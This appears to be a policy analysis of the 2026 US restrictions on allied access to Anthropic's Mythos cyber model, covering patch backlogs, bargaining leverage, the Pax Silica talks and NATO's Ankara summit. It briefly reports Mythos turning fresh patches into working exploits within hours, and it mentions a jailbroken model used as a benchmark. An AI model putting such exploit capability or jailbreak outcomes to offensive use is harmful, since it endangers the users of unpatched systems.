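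Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. In the spring, serious flaws that Preview found in open-source software took an average of two weeks to patch. Anthropic follows the industry convention of waiting about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it. Together, these periods last roughly two months, not counting the time needed to confirm and report a flaw. The June executive order allows the government 30 days, which is enough to find many flaws and patch the most urgent, but not enough for most fixes to reach every machine.

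Installing patches late has become more dangerous because attackers can learn from a patch what flaw it fixes. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave Mythos recently published patches. For one Windows flaw, it produced a first demonstration exploit within 31 minutes. In 18 of 21 cases involving the kernel, the core of the operating system, it could crash the machine. It also built eight full exploits, the slowest of which took about 5.7 hours. Anyone who installs updates weeks late, whether in the United States or an allied country, is exposed to an attacker with a model this good.

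The backlog is also long. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared the ledger's figures for September and November. The table adds the number of patches on Anthropic's dashboard, taken from an earlier VulnCheck post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), and a German check of the figures, *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026).

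| | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings and gets less than 0.5%, though the result is nearer 0.6%. This makes the record look worse than it is. The findings are candidates, which Anthropic (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities that Claude produced, before anyone has checked them, and maintainers cannot fix unreported flaws. The dashboard also counts patches whether or not the maintainer answered the report. By that count, maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 reported flaws,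 or about 12%. More than half of the reports seem to have gone out since late summer, so many maintainers had not yet had the usual 90 days.

VulnCheck also overstates the significance of the jump in duplicates from 2 to more than 1,600. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of the company's own findings, but VulnCheck treats duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone.

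Even the more favorable figures show a serious backlog. Patches rose by 208 in about two months. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to clear the reports they already had in November, even if Anthropic sent no more. Some reports need no patch. By November, curl's maintainers had published 34 of Anthropic's later reports and rejected 19 of them because they did not describe vulnerabilities. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to only 51.3%. But someone, often a volunteer, has to read each report to determine whether it needs a patch and how severe the flaw is.

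The ledger is a poor guide to how fast a US agency could fix flaws, because it leaves out the fixes that companies and governments make to their own systems. Those fixes can be much quicker. In the spring, Anthropic's customers used Claude Security to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in code they owned. An agency that controls its own software might fix the worst problems within a 30-day head start, but for open-source components it often has to wait for the same maintainers as everyone else.

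VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had so far exploited only two. This weakens both sides' claims of an emergency, although attackers might behave differently once they have comparable models.

The patch-first argument therefore supports a short, fixed delay while agencies repair the worst flaws in systems they control, but not a wait until American systems are secure, which may never happen. Mozilla reported that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the discovery rate of Mythos 5.1, so each new version gives defenders more flaws to fix before they have finished with those found by the last. In October, after six months in which most early access had gone to Americans, Anthropic conceded that Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

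A sensible delay would also vary with the kind of ally. An intelligence service that wants help with exploits could reasonably wait longest, because it poses the risks that worry Washington most. The shortest delay would suit a European company whose software runs on American government computers, because until it gets Mythos or something as good, it may leave flaws in its product that US agencies cannot fix.

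## Whether control of access gives Washington bargaining power over allies

Whatever the reason for the wait, allies that waited for Mythos wanted something that only Anthropic and Washington could give them. The Next Web called this leverage for Trump, but the word can mean several things. The United States has an *advantage* because American companies make the strongest models. An ally is *dependent* on those models if it needs them and could lose them. Washington has *leverage in use* only if it grants or withholds access to obtain something from the ally, such as a weaker law, a purchase or help in a war. Dependence does not always lead to such bargaining. For example, aircraft and phones worldwide rely on the US Global Positioning System, but foreign governments make no concessions to keep the signal.

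The claim that Trump was using access to Mythos as a bargaining tool needs four premises:

1. The best cyber models come from companies under US jurisdiction.
2. Washington can withdraw them.
3. Allies have no adequate substitute.
4. Washington ties access to what it wants from allies.

### American supply and the power to cut it off

No foreign company is known to have matched the cyber models of Anthropic and OpenAI, so there is little dispute that the best ones are American. Trump told Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot".

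The order of 12 June showed that Washington can get a model withdrawn within hours. Two days later Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the restrictions demonstrated the danger of relying too much on a few American providers, according to Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026). Canada felt exposed even though it is a very close ally that belongs to both NATO and the Five Eyes. Before the Ankara summit, IBTimes UK reported a similar European worry that access could end if Washington's political priorities changed.

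Mythos is a better bargaining tool for Washington than Fable. Barring foreigners from Fable meant cutting off Americans too, so a threat to do so is less believable because it would also hurt the United States. With Mythos, Anthropic could cut off one country's users without affecting anyone else's access.

An ally that lost access to Mythos would keep its working patches and its list of known flaws, but it could no longer use the model to find new flaws. The harm would grow with time, particularly once attackers had a comparable model, so a threat to withhold Mythos for a year is much more serious than a threat to withhold it for a month.

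Cutting allies off also works against Washington's aim of selling them American AI. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, describes a US programme to assemble packages of AI products that American-led groups of companies can sell abroad. GPPi calls the administration's use of export controls "somewhat erratic" and expects the programme to influence both Europe's pursuit of tech sovereignty and the debate over access to American models. A government that has suddenly lost access to an American product has good reason to buy an alternative if one exists.

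### What allies could use instead

A cyber agency that lost access to Mythos could not switch to what Helsing and Mistral are building, because their defence partnership does not involve searching software for flaws. The press often presents the partnership as Europe's answer to American control. According to IBTimes UK, Helsing is a German company, founded in 2021, that makes software for weapons, military vehicles and operational planning. France's Mistral is the closest European competitor to OpenAI. In 2025 they agreed to put AI models into military systems to help people make decisions, understand their surroundings and communicate with the machines. This might make Europe less dependent on American AI on the battlefield.

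Mistral could train a model for cyber work, but it would need enormous computing power. In December, Mistral and ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, announced that they would build computing infrastructure in Europe for training advanced models, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*, a Romanian report on a summit in Paris. The European Commission is planning seven large AI computing centres, is mobilising about €30 billion for them, and estimates that "tech sovereignty" needs at least €500 billion of investment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Such projects take years, whereas Anthropic released four versions of Mythos between April and November.

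OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was a much closer substitute. The Commission already had access to it when the export controls on Mythos ended. Newsquawk's *The US and Europe have discussed creating a “trusted partner” scheme* quotes a June Financial Times report that called the underlying model, GPT-5.5, "similarly advanced" to Mythos. OpenAI was then giving access to ENISA and NATO. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of GPT-5.5, with a wide margin of error. An agency with GPT-5.5-Cyber would probably miss some flaws that Mythos would find, but it would be far better off than an agency with neither model.

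If Anthropic raised its prices, had a long outage or quarrelled with the Pentagon again, an ally with an OpenAI account could keep working. The account would be much less useful in a dispute with Washington, because both companies answer to the US government. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group, and it later asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in September that the administration had also reviewed GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026). He said the review was voluntary, then added, "But we of course did it."

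Chinese open-weight models avoid that problem because their makers publish the weights, so anyone can download the models and run them on their own computers. Neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a copy on a server in Warsaw. The Polish agency that owned the server could also use the model to examine secret code without showing the code to any supplier, which it could not do with Mythos under Anthropic's normal terms.

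Chinese open-weight models can do some of the work. Kimi K2.7 matched the jailbroken Fable on the tasks in the Amazon report, though Anthropic considered those tasks routine. There is no comparable evidence that a Chinese model can carry out the long attacks that Mythos completed for UK AISI. A NATO ministry would also have to consider that a Chinese company might have trained its model to overlook certain flaws, which is hard to rule out by testing. GPPi notes that Washington has debated restricting US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and a European supplier with American customers might be pressed to follow any such rule.

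Allies have adequate substitutes for routine checks of their own code, but for the hardest work the only good alternative is another American model. They therefore depend more on Washington than on Anthropic, and could lose more if the government restricted Anthropic and the other model's developer at once.

### The trusted-partner talks

The best opportunity for a bargain came at the G7 summit in Evian, France, which opened three days after the export order. According to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*, representatives of several countries raised the idea of a "trusted partners" scheme with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at a dinner on 15 June. The scheme would let allied countries or companies use the most advanced American models despite the restrictions. The Financial Times, which broke the story, also reported that Lutnick discussed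 the proposal with European diplomats, according to an excerpt quoted by Newsquawk.

Diplomats confirmed the talks to Reuters (Rose, Rinke and colleagues, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). One source said the partners could be countries or companies, and another expected no public statement. A later version in Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), gives the purpose as helping G7 countries build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China.

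In these accounts the allies asked for an exemption, and nobody reports what Lutnick wanted in return. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* reads the formula as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure, since Washington did not want to open the models to everyone but could not completely shut out its allies. On that reading, the allies had some bargaining power.

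The Europeans were polite about the order in Evian. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported that they were likely to avoid the dispute over Anthropic and lobby for Europe to count as a trusted partner. At a lunch with G7 leaders and AI executives, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen praised American efforts to make AI companies release powerful models responsibly, according to Reuters. She also argued that letting Europeans use the best models was in both sides' interest.

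Allies may have held back criticism because they wanted access, which would be a mild effect of leverage. But von der Leyen may well have meant the praise, since she compared testing AI to testing planes before they fly, and the EU wants such tests too. And her colleague Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had not held back two days earlier, when she said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and that the episode showed why Europe needed technological sovereignty. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reported both remarks.

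### Pax Silica and what Washington wanted from Europe

In December 2025, the US State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative to build a coalition against China in the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* explains that Jacob Helberg, the department's under secretary for economic affairs, leads it. Washington needs partners because American companies do not control every stage of these supply chains. Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* calls the Netherlands, which had not yet signed, a crucial player in semiconductors. So Washington wanted something from Europe, which gave Europe some leverage.

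The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), 13 days after the export order. Virkkunen had been in Washington that same week and raised the ban with the administration, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*. The United States was also offering the EU a separate partnership on AI. Of all the events in the public record, these look most like a trade, because the ban, the request to lift it and the EU's signature all came up between the United States and the EU within two weeks.

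However, the EU had been moving towards signing before the order. MLex's *EU joins US-initiative to bolster AI tech supply chains* (2026) reports that it joined after months of internal deliberation. Sweden and Finland had joined on their own in May, and the Commission wanted the EU to join as a whole so that its members would not drift apart, according to 李's *美国据称寻求与欧盟建立AI伙伴关系，聚焦监管协调与供应链安全*, a Chinese summary of American press reports. France had been the main holdout. The order may have made the remaining doubters more or less willing to sign, but no published account reports either effect.

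The EU's signature did not bring it quick access to Mythos 5. The day after it signed, Lutnick released the model to more than 100 American institutions and no European ones. ENISA waited until September for access, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported. Britain, an early member of Pax Silica, still missed out on Mythos 5.1.

Pax Silica membership also does little to predict which countries had participants join Project Glasswing in June. Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had signed Pax Silica months earlier, but none is on the reported list of countries with new participants. Canada, France, Italy and Spain are on that list but are not among the Pax Silica members named in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The newspaper counts a few more members than it names, so one or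 two of the four might belong. Anthropic chose the participants, so the mismatch is better evidence of its criteria than of the White House's. But if Washington had been offering Mythos as a reward for joining Pax Silica, some of the early members would probably have received it.

The AI partnership came closer to the open dispute between Washington and Brussels over the EU's regulation of American technology companies. On the day the EU signed Pax Silica, 35 countries endorsed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published in full. They pledged to promote "pro-innovation regulation" and to explore exporting AI products together. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the declaration as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The passages of the EU draft that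 李 translates closely match the declaration. Some EU governments worried that Washington would use the partnership to promote its own AI industry in Europe.

The declaration makes fairly clear to allies what Washington would like. But it does not mention Mythos or any other restricted model, and the access it promises to expand is to computing power. Nothing in the text entitles a country that signed it to a cyber model.

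### Evidence for and against a condition

Trump's remarks to Axios are weak evidence of a bargain because he did not name anything that Europe could do to get Mythos. He said that Europe "has to be very careful" because it was losing its way entrepreneurially, and he criticised Britain for not using energy from the North Sea. Axios treated the restrictions as part of a "transactional approach to alliances", which fairly describes how Trump deals with allies in general.

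Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, came closer to naming a demand. Dawn's *Envoy warns EU to side with US in ‘AI war’ with China* (2026) reports that at a conference in June, a week before the export order, he urged Europe to side with the United States in its "AI war" with China and objected to EU plans to reduce its dependence on American technology. Calea Europeană's Romanian article *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială* reports that in September he said he would argue for AI cooperation with the EU, but that the United States would not let others regulate its companies so heavily that it failed to outpace China. Puzder was setting a limit on cooperation in general, and by then ENISA had access to Mythos 5 even though the EU had not repealed its AI Act.

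Officials gave security reasons for the restrictions. Helberg said on 25 June that the United States was releasing its most advanced models carefully so that "friends and partners" would not suffer attacks. This explanation is awkward because the allies wanted Mythos to protect themselves from attacks. Still, Helberg did not ask them for anything.

The export order was also badly suited to bargaining because it applied equally to every foreign country, including France, Japan and Israel. To reward an ally, Washington would have had to treat it better than the others. The order even locked out Anthropic's own foreign engineers, from whom the administration had nothing to gain. The release of 26 June distinguished only between American organisations and everyone else.

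The administration did obtain commitments in return for lifting the order, but they came from Anthropic. Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded them, so the administration was willing to put a bargain in writing when it had made one.

The administration was also willing to pressure NATO allies in public. Axios' *Trump's Iran grudge hangs over NATO summit* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a six-month review of US forces in Europe while calling allies "shameful" for refusing to let the United States use their bases to strike Iran. The administration was also cutting its army brigades in Europe from four to three. The US ambassador to NATO said that Trump would push allies to move faster towards spending 5% of GDP on defense. Officials who spoke this openly about troops and money had no obvious reason to keep a demand about Mythos quiet, though they could have made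 one in private.

No official has publicly offered an ally Mythos in exchange for a concession, and no published agreement makes access conditional on one. On 1 July, while an EU delegation was in the United States to plan a technology dialogue, the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier ruled out concessions on EU law in advance, saying that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". His statement suggests that some people in Brussels feared Washington might ask for them. Such a fear would be evidence that the EU depends on the United States for access, but only an actual request would show Washington using that dependence as leverage.

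| Arrangement | What it asks of allies | What it offers on restricted models |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted-partner scheme, discussed in June | No published terms | Access for chosen countries or companies |
| Pax Silica, joined by the EU in June | Cooperation on AI supply chains | No known promise of access |
| AI Opportunity statement, June | Pro-innovation regulation | Nothing specific |
| EU-US technology dialogue, in preparation in July | No published demands | A place on the expected agenda |

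### The F-35 comparison

Turkey, the summit's host, had faced a very different kind of American refusal. In 2019 the United States excluded it from the programme to build and buy the F-35 fighter jet after it bought S-400 air defence missiles from Russia. American officials feared that operating both together would help Russia learn how to detect the jet. In the defence authorisation act for 2020, Congress barred Turkey from receiving the jets until US officials certified that it no longer had the missiles.

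The Turkish government therefore knew why it had lost access and how to regain it. It could weigh the jets against the missiles, and it kept the missiles for years. Washington was using access as leverage, although it did not get what it had asked for.

On the first day of the Ankara summit, Trump said he would lift the sanctions he had imposed on Turkey over its purchase of the missiles. Cook, Fraser and colleagues (2026) wrote for the Associated Press, in *‘Sometimes you get along with the toughest people’*, that Turkey still faced legal hurdles to getting the jets. They did not report that Turkey had given up the missiles. Trump praised Turkey's loyalty during the Iran war and said he would not have come to the summit without his close ties to its president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

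An ally that wanted Mythos in June had no condition to meet. Officials explained the order to Anthropic only verbally, and the one known remedy, better safeguards and closer cooperation, was up to Anthropic. The Dutch government could not have regained access for its companies by changing a law or cancelling a contract, because nobody had told it to do either. Without a stated condition, leverage is less effective and harder to prove. A government will not concede much for access if it does not know what Washington wants, or if it suspects that the next model will bring another ban.

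The Turkish case also suggests how access to Mythos could become a bargaining tool without a written condition. Trump eased his position on Turkey because he liked how its government had behaved. If he decided on access to models in the same way, an ally might seek his general goodwill by buying American weapons or keeping quiet about a trade dispute, hoping this would help it get access. Outsiders would find it very hard to link such a favour to model access.

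### Who would decide that a partner is trusted

A test of trust could be based on security. An organisation would qualify if it protected its accounts, kept records of how it used the model and stored its findings safely. Anthropic asks roughly this of its customers, and a well-run Estonian agency could pass. The test could instead be based on nationality, with members of a certain alliance admitted while others wait, or on politics, with access going to governments that support American policy. Only a political test would automatically create bargaining power, but a government that sets a vague security test can easily use it for political ends.

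The State Department has not said which test it prefers. Its spokesperson told Politico before the Ankara summit that every ally must adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities". "Trusted" here describes the technology rather than the ally, and the department presumably meant American products. Asked about the Anthropic restrictions in June, a department representative told The National that American technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies were compatible, and that Pax Silica was "built exactly on that understanding". This is the only known official statement that connects Pax Silica with the restrictions. It implies that members should accept American controls and does not promise them an exemption.

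The United Arab Emirates wanted a say in the test. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for science and technology, told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process, so that countries would apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". Shared standards would reduce Washington's leverage, because an ally that met them could object if it were still refused access. They would also require the ally to deny the technology to others. The Emirates is not in NATO, and such a test might put a well-prepared Gulf state ahead of a member with weak security.

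Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said in November that Australia should have priority access to the best American AI tools and that the administration had been wrong to withhold Mythos from the Five Eyes, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. There is a strong case for trusting the Five Eyes governments with a cyber model because they already share secret intelligence. But only the United States, Britain and Canada belong to both the Five Eyes and NATO. Priority for the Five Eyes would put Australia and New Zealand ahead of the other 29 NATO members, including all six that have a land border with Russia.

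David Wroe, who directs AI security work at the Australian organisation Good Ancestors, welcomed Trahan's comments but thought American caution was understandable. He wanted the United States to build AI infrastructure in trusted countries, and Anthropic is considering Australia as a site for training its models. Hosting a data centre would give an ally some bargaining power, though Anthropic, as an American company, would still be subject to American law.

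### Where the US-EU talks stand

The EU and the United States were planning a technology dialogue before the dispute over Mythos began. Agence Europe's *European Commission and Washington to launch dialogue to strengthen cooperation* reported the Commission's announcement on 1 April that the two sides were discussing how to set it up. Anthropic announced Mythos six days later. At the time, their main dispute was over the EU's digital rules, and several large technology companies were challenging the fees they owed under one of them. By July, according to Axios, the planned agenda had grown to include frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity, but the two sides were still settling how often to meet and at what level.

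In September Virkkunen told Axios that the EU was writing its own framework for testing models before release and for trusted-partner access. Discussions with the other G7 members were continuing. An EU framework could make it harder for Washington to refuse access on security grounds by setting out which European organisations are fit to hold such a model, but it could not make an American company supply them.

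Washington next asked for Pax Silica to become a broader pact on economic security, but EU countries objected to vague definitions, the American term "super intelligence" and possible limits on their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, signed the pact as the San Francisco Declaration. The Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands did not sign that day, though Helberg expected them to sign the following week, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

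The San Francisco Declaration recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Its signatories also affirm that they should cooperate to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access". The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) says these include software and knowledge whose theft would give an enemy a significant military or intelligence advantage. Mythos seems to fit that description. The partners have therefore agreed to help guard such models, but Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e "dichiarazione di San Francisco"* points out that the declaration is not binding and guarantees Europe no share of the technology.

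The EU's hesitation is a small test of Washington's bargaining power. European governments would have had a strong reason to sign at once if they had thought that signing would secure their access to Mythos, but they spent the days before the ceremony objecting to the wording. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian AI company Cohere, had described this approach to Axios in July. He said governments would join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they could, and "build around what we can't".

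In Paris in December, von der Leyen said the United States and China had both restricted access to leading technologies over the past year, and she called for investment where Europe's dependence was most dangerous. EU leaders plan to return to AI on 5 February 2027. The two sides have published no agreement on who counts as a trusted partner.

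## How NATO handled the question at Ankara and afterwards

NATO's leaders said in their Ankara declaration of 8 July that they were adopting powerful AI models. They did not say whose models, or what an ally should do if it could not get them. The significance of that omission depends partly on how NATO writes such declarations and what it has the power to decide.

### How NATO agrees on a text

All 32 governments have to accept a joint text, so any one of them can keep a sentence out. The leaders do little of the drafting. Their ambassadors to NATO approve the declaration beforehand. According to Al Arabiya English's *NATO allies confirm ‘ironclad commitment’ to collective defense in summit declaration* (2026), the Ankara text confirmed what Reuters had reported a week earlier from the ambassadors' version. A subject missing from that version had little chance of being added during one working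 session.

This happened to a proposal about Ukraine in the spring. At a closed meeting of ambassadors in April, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, suggested that each country give Ukraine 0.25% of its GDP, according to *The 2026 NATO Summit in Ankara (7-8 July 2026)*, a briefing from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (Cole, Simonet and Späth, 2026). Some major members opposed the idea, and it does not appear in the declaration. The leaders pledged a total of €70 billion for 2026 without fixing each country's share.

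The 32 governments can decide together how to defend NATO's own networks, what its agencies buy and which capabilities each member should aim for, but they cannot issue a US export licence or make Anthropic accept a customer. Even if every leader in Ankara had agreed that allies should have Mythos, Anthropic would still have had to agree to supply it, and the Commerce Department could still have stopped it.

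NATO's leaders could have agreed on a general statement about sharing AI models. NATO could not have enforced it, but it would have had some value, because Trump would have been one of the leaders making it and the others could have reminded him of it. The leaders often make commitments on matters that national governments control. Each country sets its own defence budget, for example, but all of them have promised to reach 5% of GDP. In Ankara they also promised to keep working to "eliminate defence trade barriers among Allies", and such barriers normally include national export rules.

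### What officials expected

The Next Web repeated only part of Politico's pre-summit report, but mitk.am's *ՆԱՏՕ-ի գագաթնաժողովի շուրջ արհեստական բանականության անվտանգության հարցեր են առաջանում* (2026) appears to be an Armenian translation of the full article. The official who expected only brief mentions of AI and cyber was speaking anonymously about private conversations among NATO members. The ambassadors approved the declaration at about the same time, so this official may have been describing a finished text rather than making a prediction.

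A different official said the State Department's cyber bureau was staying away because offices in the department were still negotiating over which of them would handle AI. At the 2024 summit, Nate Fick, then the US cyber ambassador, had met Ukrainian officials on the sidelines. In Ankara, allies who wanted to discuss Mythos would not have had an obvious American diplomat to approach, although the decisions lay with the White House and the Commerce Department anyway.

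Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, called on NATO to adapt to AI but did not complain about Washington in her published remarks. Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, came closer to addressing the dispute when she said that allies should coordinate as closely as possible while their adversaries made rapid progress. As a member of the opposition, she could not promise allies access, though she could tell them that some in Congress wanted them to have it.

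The White House official quoted by Politico did not promise it either. According to mitk.am, the official said the administration was working closely with allies on collective security without making concessions on leading innovation. NATO's spokespeople did not answer Politico's questions about AI and cyber talks at the summit.

Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, the former head of NATO cyber policy, made the prediction that is easiest to check. She expected discussions in the margins but not in the formal meeting, because governments only raise subjects there that are mature enough for consensus. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's summary of the article, *Inteligența artificială ar putea fi folosită de Donald Trump ca armă*, has almost the same wording.

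### What the declaration contains

NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* has six points, the last of which thanks Turkey for its hospitality. Everything that explicitly concerns AI or cyber is in the third point, in three short passages:

- The leaders say that NATO's deterrence rests on nuclear, conventional and missile defence forces, "complemented by space and cyber assets".
- They include "cutting edge technologies" in a list of capabilities they are investing in, along with long-range missiles, drones and intelligence.
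- They write: "We are developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models."

The official was therefore right that the mentions would be brief. In the fifth point, the leaders also refer to "hybrid threats", a phrase that usually covers cyberattacks, but they don't name any. They don't mention Anthropic, export controls, trusted partners or access to models anywhere.

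The declaration's sentence about adopting AI models resembles the State Department's call before the summit for every ally to adopt "trusted" AI. The leaders dropped the word "trusted", so the declaration does not commit allies to American products, and a government could keep the promise with a French model. A government that had been refused Mythos also could not cite the sentence as grounds for a complaint.

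The leaders may also have meant a different kind of AI, used for planning and running operations. They mention the models together with a "warfighting cloud", presumably shared computing services for military data, and the sentence does not mention searching software for flaws.

The declaration has only six points and had to leave out most of what NATO does, so its omission of a dispute that had worried so many allies is less surprising. *Don't Look Back in Ankara* (2026), an article from Dublin City University, contrasts those six points with the nearly forty that leaders agreed on in Washington in 2024.

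NATO's separate, longer list of the summit's results does not include access to models either. Under innovation and technology, NATO (2026) lists an Innovation Scale-Up Package to guide the adoption of new technology, a "Front Door for Industry" to improve its dealings with innovators, and more than $40 billion for counter-drone capabilities over five years. The Front Door might make it easier for an AI company to sell to NATO, but allies that wanted Mythos in June already had a company they wanted to buy from, and their problem was whether it could supply them.

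### Public silence and private talks

Rutte did not mention AI when he outlined the summit's agenda at a press conference on 6 July. According to NATO's (2026) transcript, he promised to put innovation "front and centre", but his examples were drones, missiles and interceptors. None of the first ten reporters he called on asked about AI. They asked about subjects including Greenland, Iran, Ukraine, Russian harassment of a British warship, a Chinese missile test and nuclear weapons.

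He did talk openly about dependence on the United States, saying it was not sustainable for 600 million people in the richest part of the world to be "so overly dependent" on a country of 350 million for their defence against Russia. But he was talking about conventional forces, where the Trump administration also wants Europe to do more, whereas an ally that wanted Mythos was asking for more from the United States.

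Experts who assessed the summit afterwards didn't discuss access either. The Atlantic Council published eleven takeaways, on subjects as varied as Syria's place on the US terrorism list and the date of the next summit, but only one discusses AI models. In it, LeAnne Noelani Howard, a former White House adviser on NATO, says the warfighting cloud and powerful AI models are next on the agenda, and warns that "agreement may be harder to reach" on them than on the weapons deals announced in Ankara. She doesn't say why, and she doesn't discuss American restrictions.

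The omission by Cole and colleagues is more significant, because they set out to identify problems that the summit had avoided. They list six, including the lack of a timetable for American troop withdrawals and Europe's growing reliance on American weapons. Access to commercial AI models is not on the list, although they mention AI among the American capabilities that Europeans would miss if US forces left. One of the three writers, Johannes Späth, studies the influence of big technology companies on geopolitics, so they probably knew about the dispute.

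One source, the Dukakis Institute's *From Ankara to Boston*, claims that allies "debated access to America’s most advanced AI systems" at the summit. The essay, which argues for American stewardship of AI, makes this claim in its opening but names no participant or meeting there. It then says that the question "ran beneath every session", which sounds more like interpretation than a report of what someone said. This evidence is too weak to show that a debate took place.

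None of this shows what people said in private. Leaders and ministers also do business on the sidelines of summits. Japan, South Korea and the United States reached an agreement in Ankara on developing small nuclear reactors, which became public only because the three governments wanted it to. A Dutch minister who privately asked an American official about Mythos would probably not have announced it. Cyber officials also had other ways to talk. The German Marshall Fund wrote in July that trust between European and American cyber specialists had survived the export restrictions, thanks to years of joint operations and shared intelligence. Tiirmaa-Klaar was right that the subject would stay out of the formal text. She also expected talks in the margins, which the public record neither confirms nor refutes.

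### Why the leaders left access out

NATO may have stayed silent because the allies had no common position, wanted to avoid a quarrel with Trump, or thought each of them should settle access with Washington directly.

Tiirmaa-Klaar's remark supports the lack of a common position, although The Next Web's summary changes its meaning slightly. In the summary, she says that allies avoid topics that lack consensus, which suggests a known disagreement. In the fuller versions, she speaks of topics that are not yet mature enough for consensus, which would include a topic on which governments have not worked out what they want. That describes early July well. The export order had ended only about a week before the summit, and the White House would not finish its framework for new models until August, so even a helpful American ambassador would have had trouble telling the other allies what US policy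 was.

NATO also had little earlier discussion to build on. At a pre-summit briefing by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), one speaker said the alliance had never held a full summit discussion of how AI was changing warfare. The speaker expected allies to start with basic questions, such as which AI systems they controlled and which could work together.

The declaration's treatment of Iran and Russia shows why such groundwork matters. The allies disagreed sharply about both countries, but the text mentions both. Cole and colleagues note that the leaders kept wording from earlier statements on Russia, and that the sentence on Iran's nuclear programme restates a minimal position NATO had held for years. Drafters can reuse earlier wording when governments disagree about new wording, but the dispute over Mythos was three months old, so they had none to reuse.

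But nobody has reported that an ally proposed a sentence on access or that another objected to one. The allies may never have taken the subject far enough for a lack of consensus to block it.

NATO had tried to avoid a quarrel with Trump before. OSW's *NATO summit in The Hague* (2025), an analysis by a Warsaw research institute, explains that NATO kept the 2025 summit and its five-point declaration minimal to avoid contentious issues with the new administration. The pressure remained a year later. PBS News' *NATO chief faces challenge at summit as Trump demands 'loyalty'* (2026), an Associated Press report from Ankara, describes how Rutte had spent much of his time in office trying to keep the United States committed to NATO, using "outright flattery" to dissuade Trump from leaving. A complaint about AI models would have fit poorly with that effort.

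By the summer of 2026, however, allies had become less cautious about antagonising Trump. *‘The boy who cried wolf’* (2026), an extract from Politico's coverage posted by RUSI, a London defence institute, reports "a bit of a shift" from 2025, when allies had taken far more care. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, answered Trump's renewed threats over Greenland by saying that her country would defend itself. Canada's prime minister had already criticised dependence on American AI providers in June, before the summit.

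This boldness counts only partly against the explanation. Frederiksen did not need Trump's consent to answer him in public, but the allies needed it for every line of the declaration, which does not mention Greenland. Leaders could therefore speak freely to reporters while their ambassadors kept the joint text uncontroversial. The explanation's greater weakness is that all this evidence concerns the summit in general, and none of it shows that anyone kept AI models off the agenda for Trump's sake.

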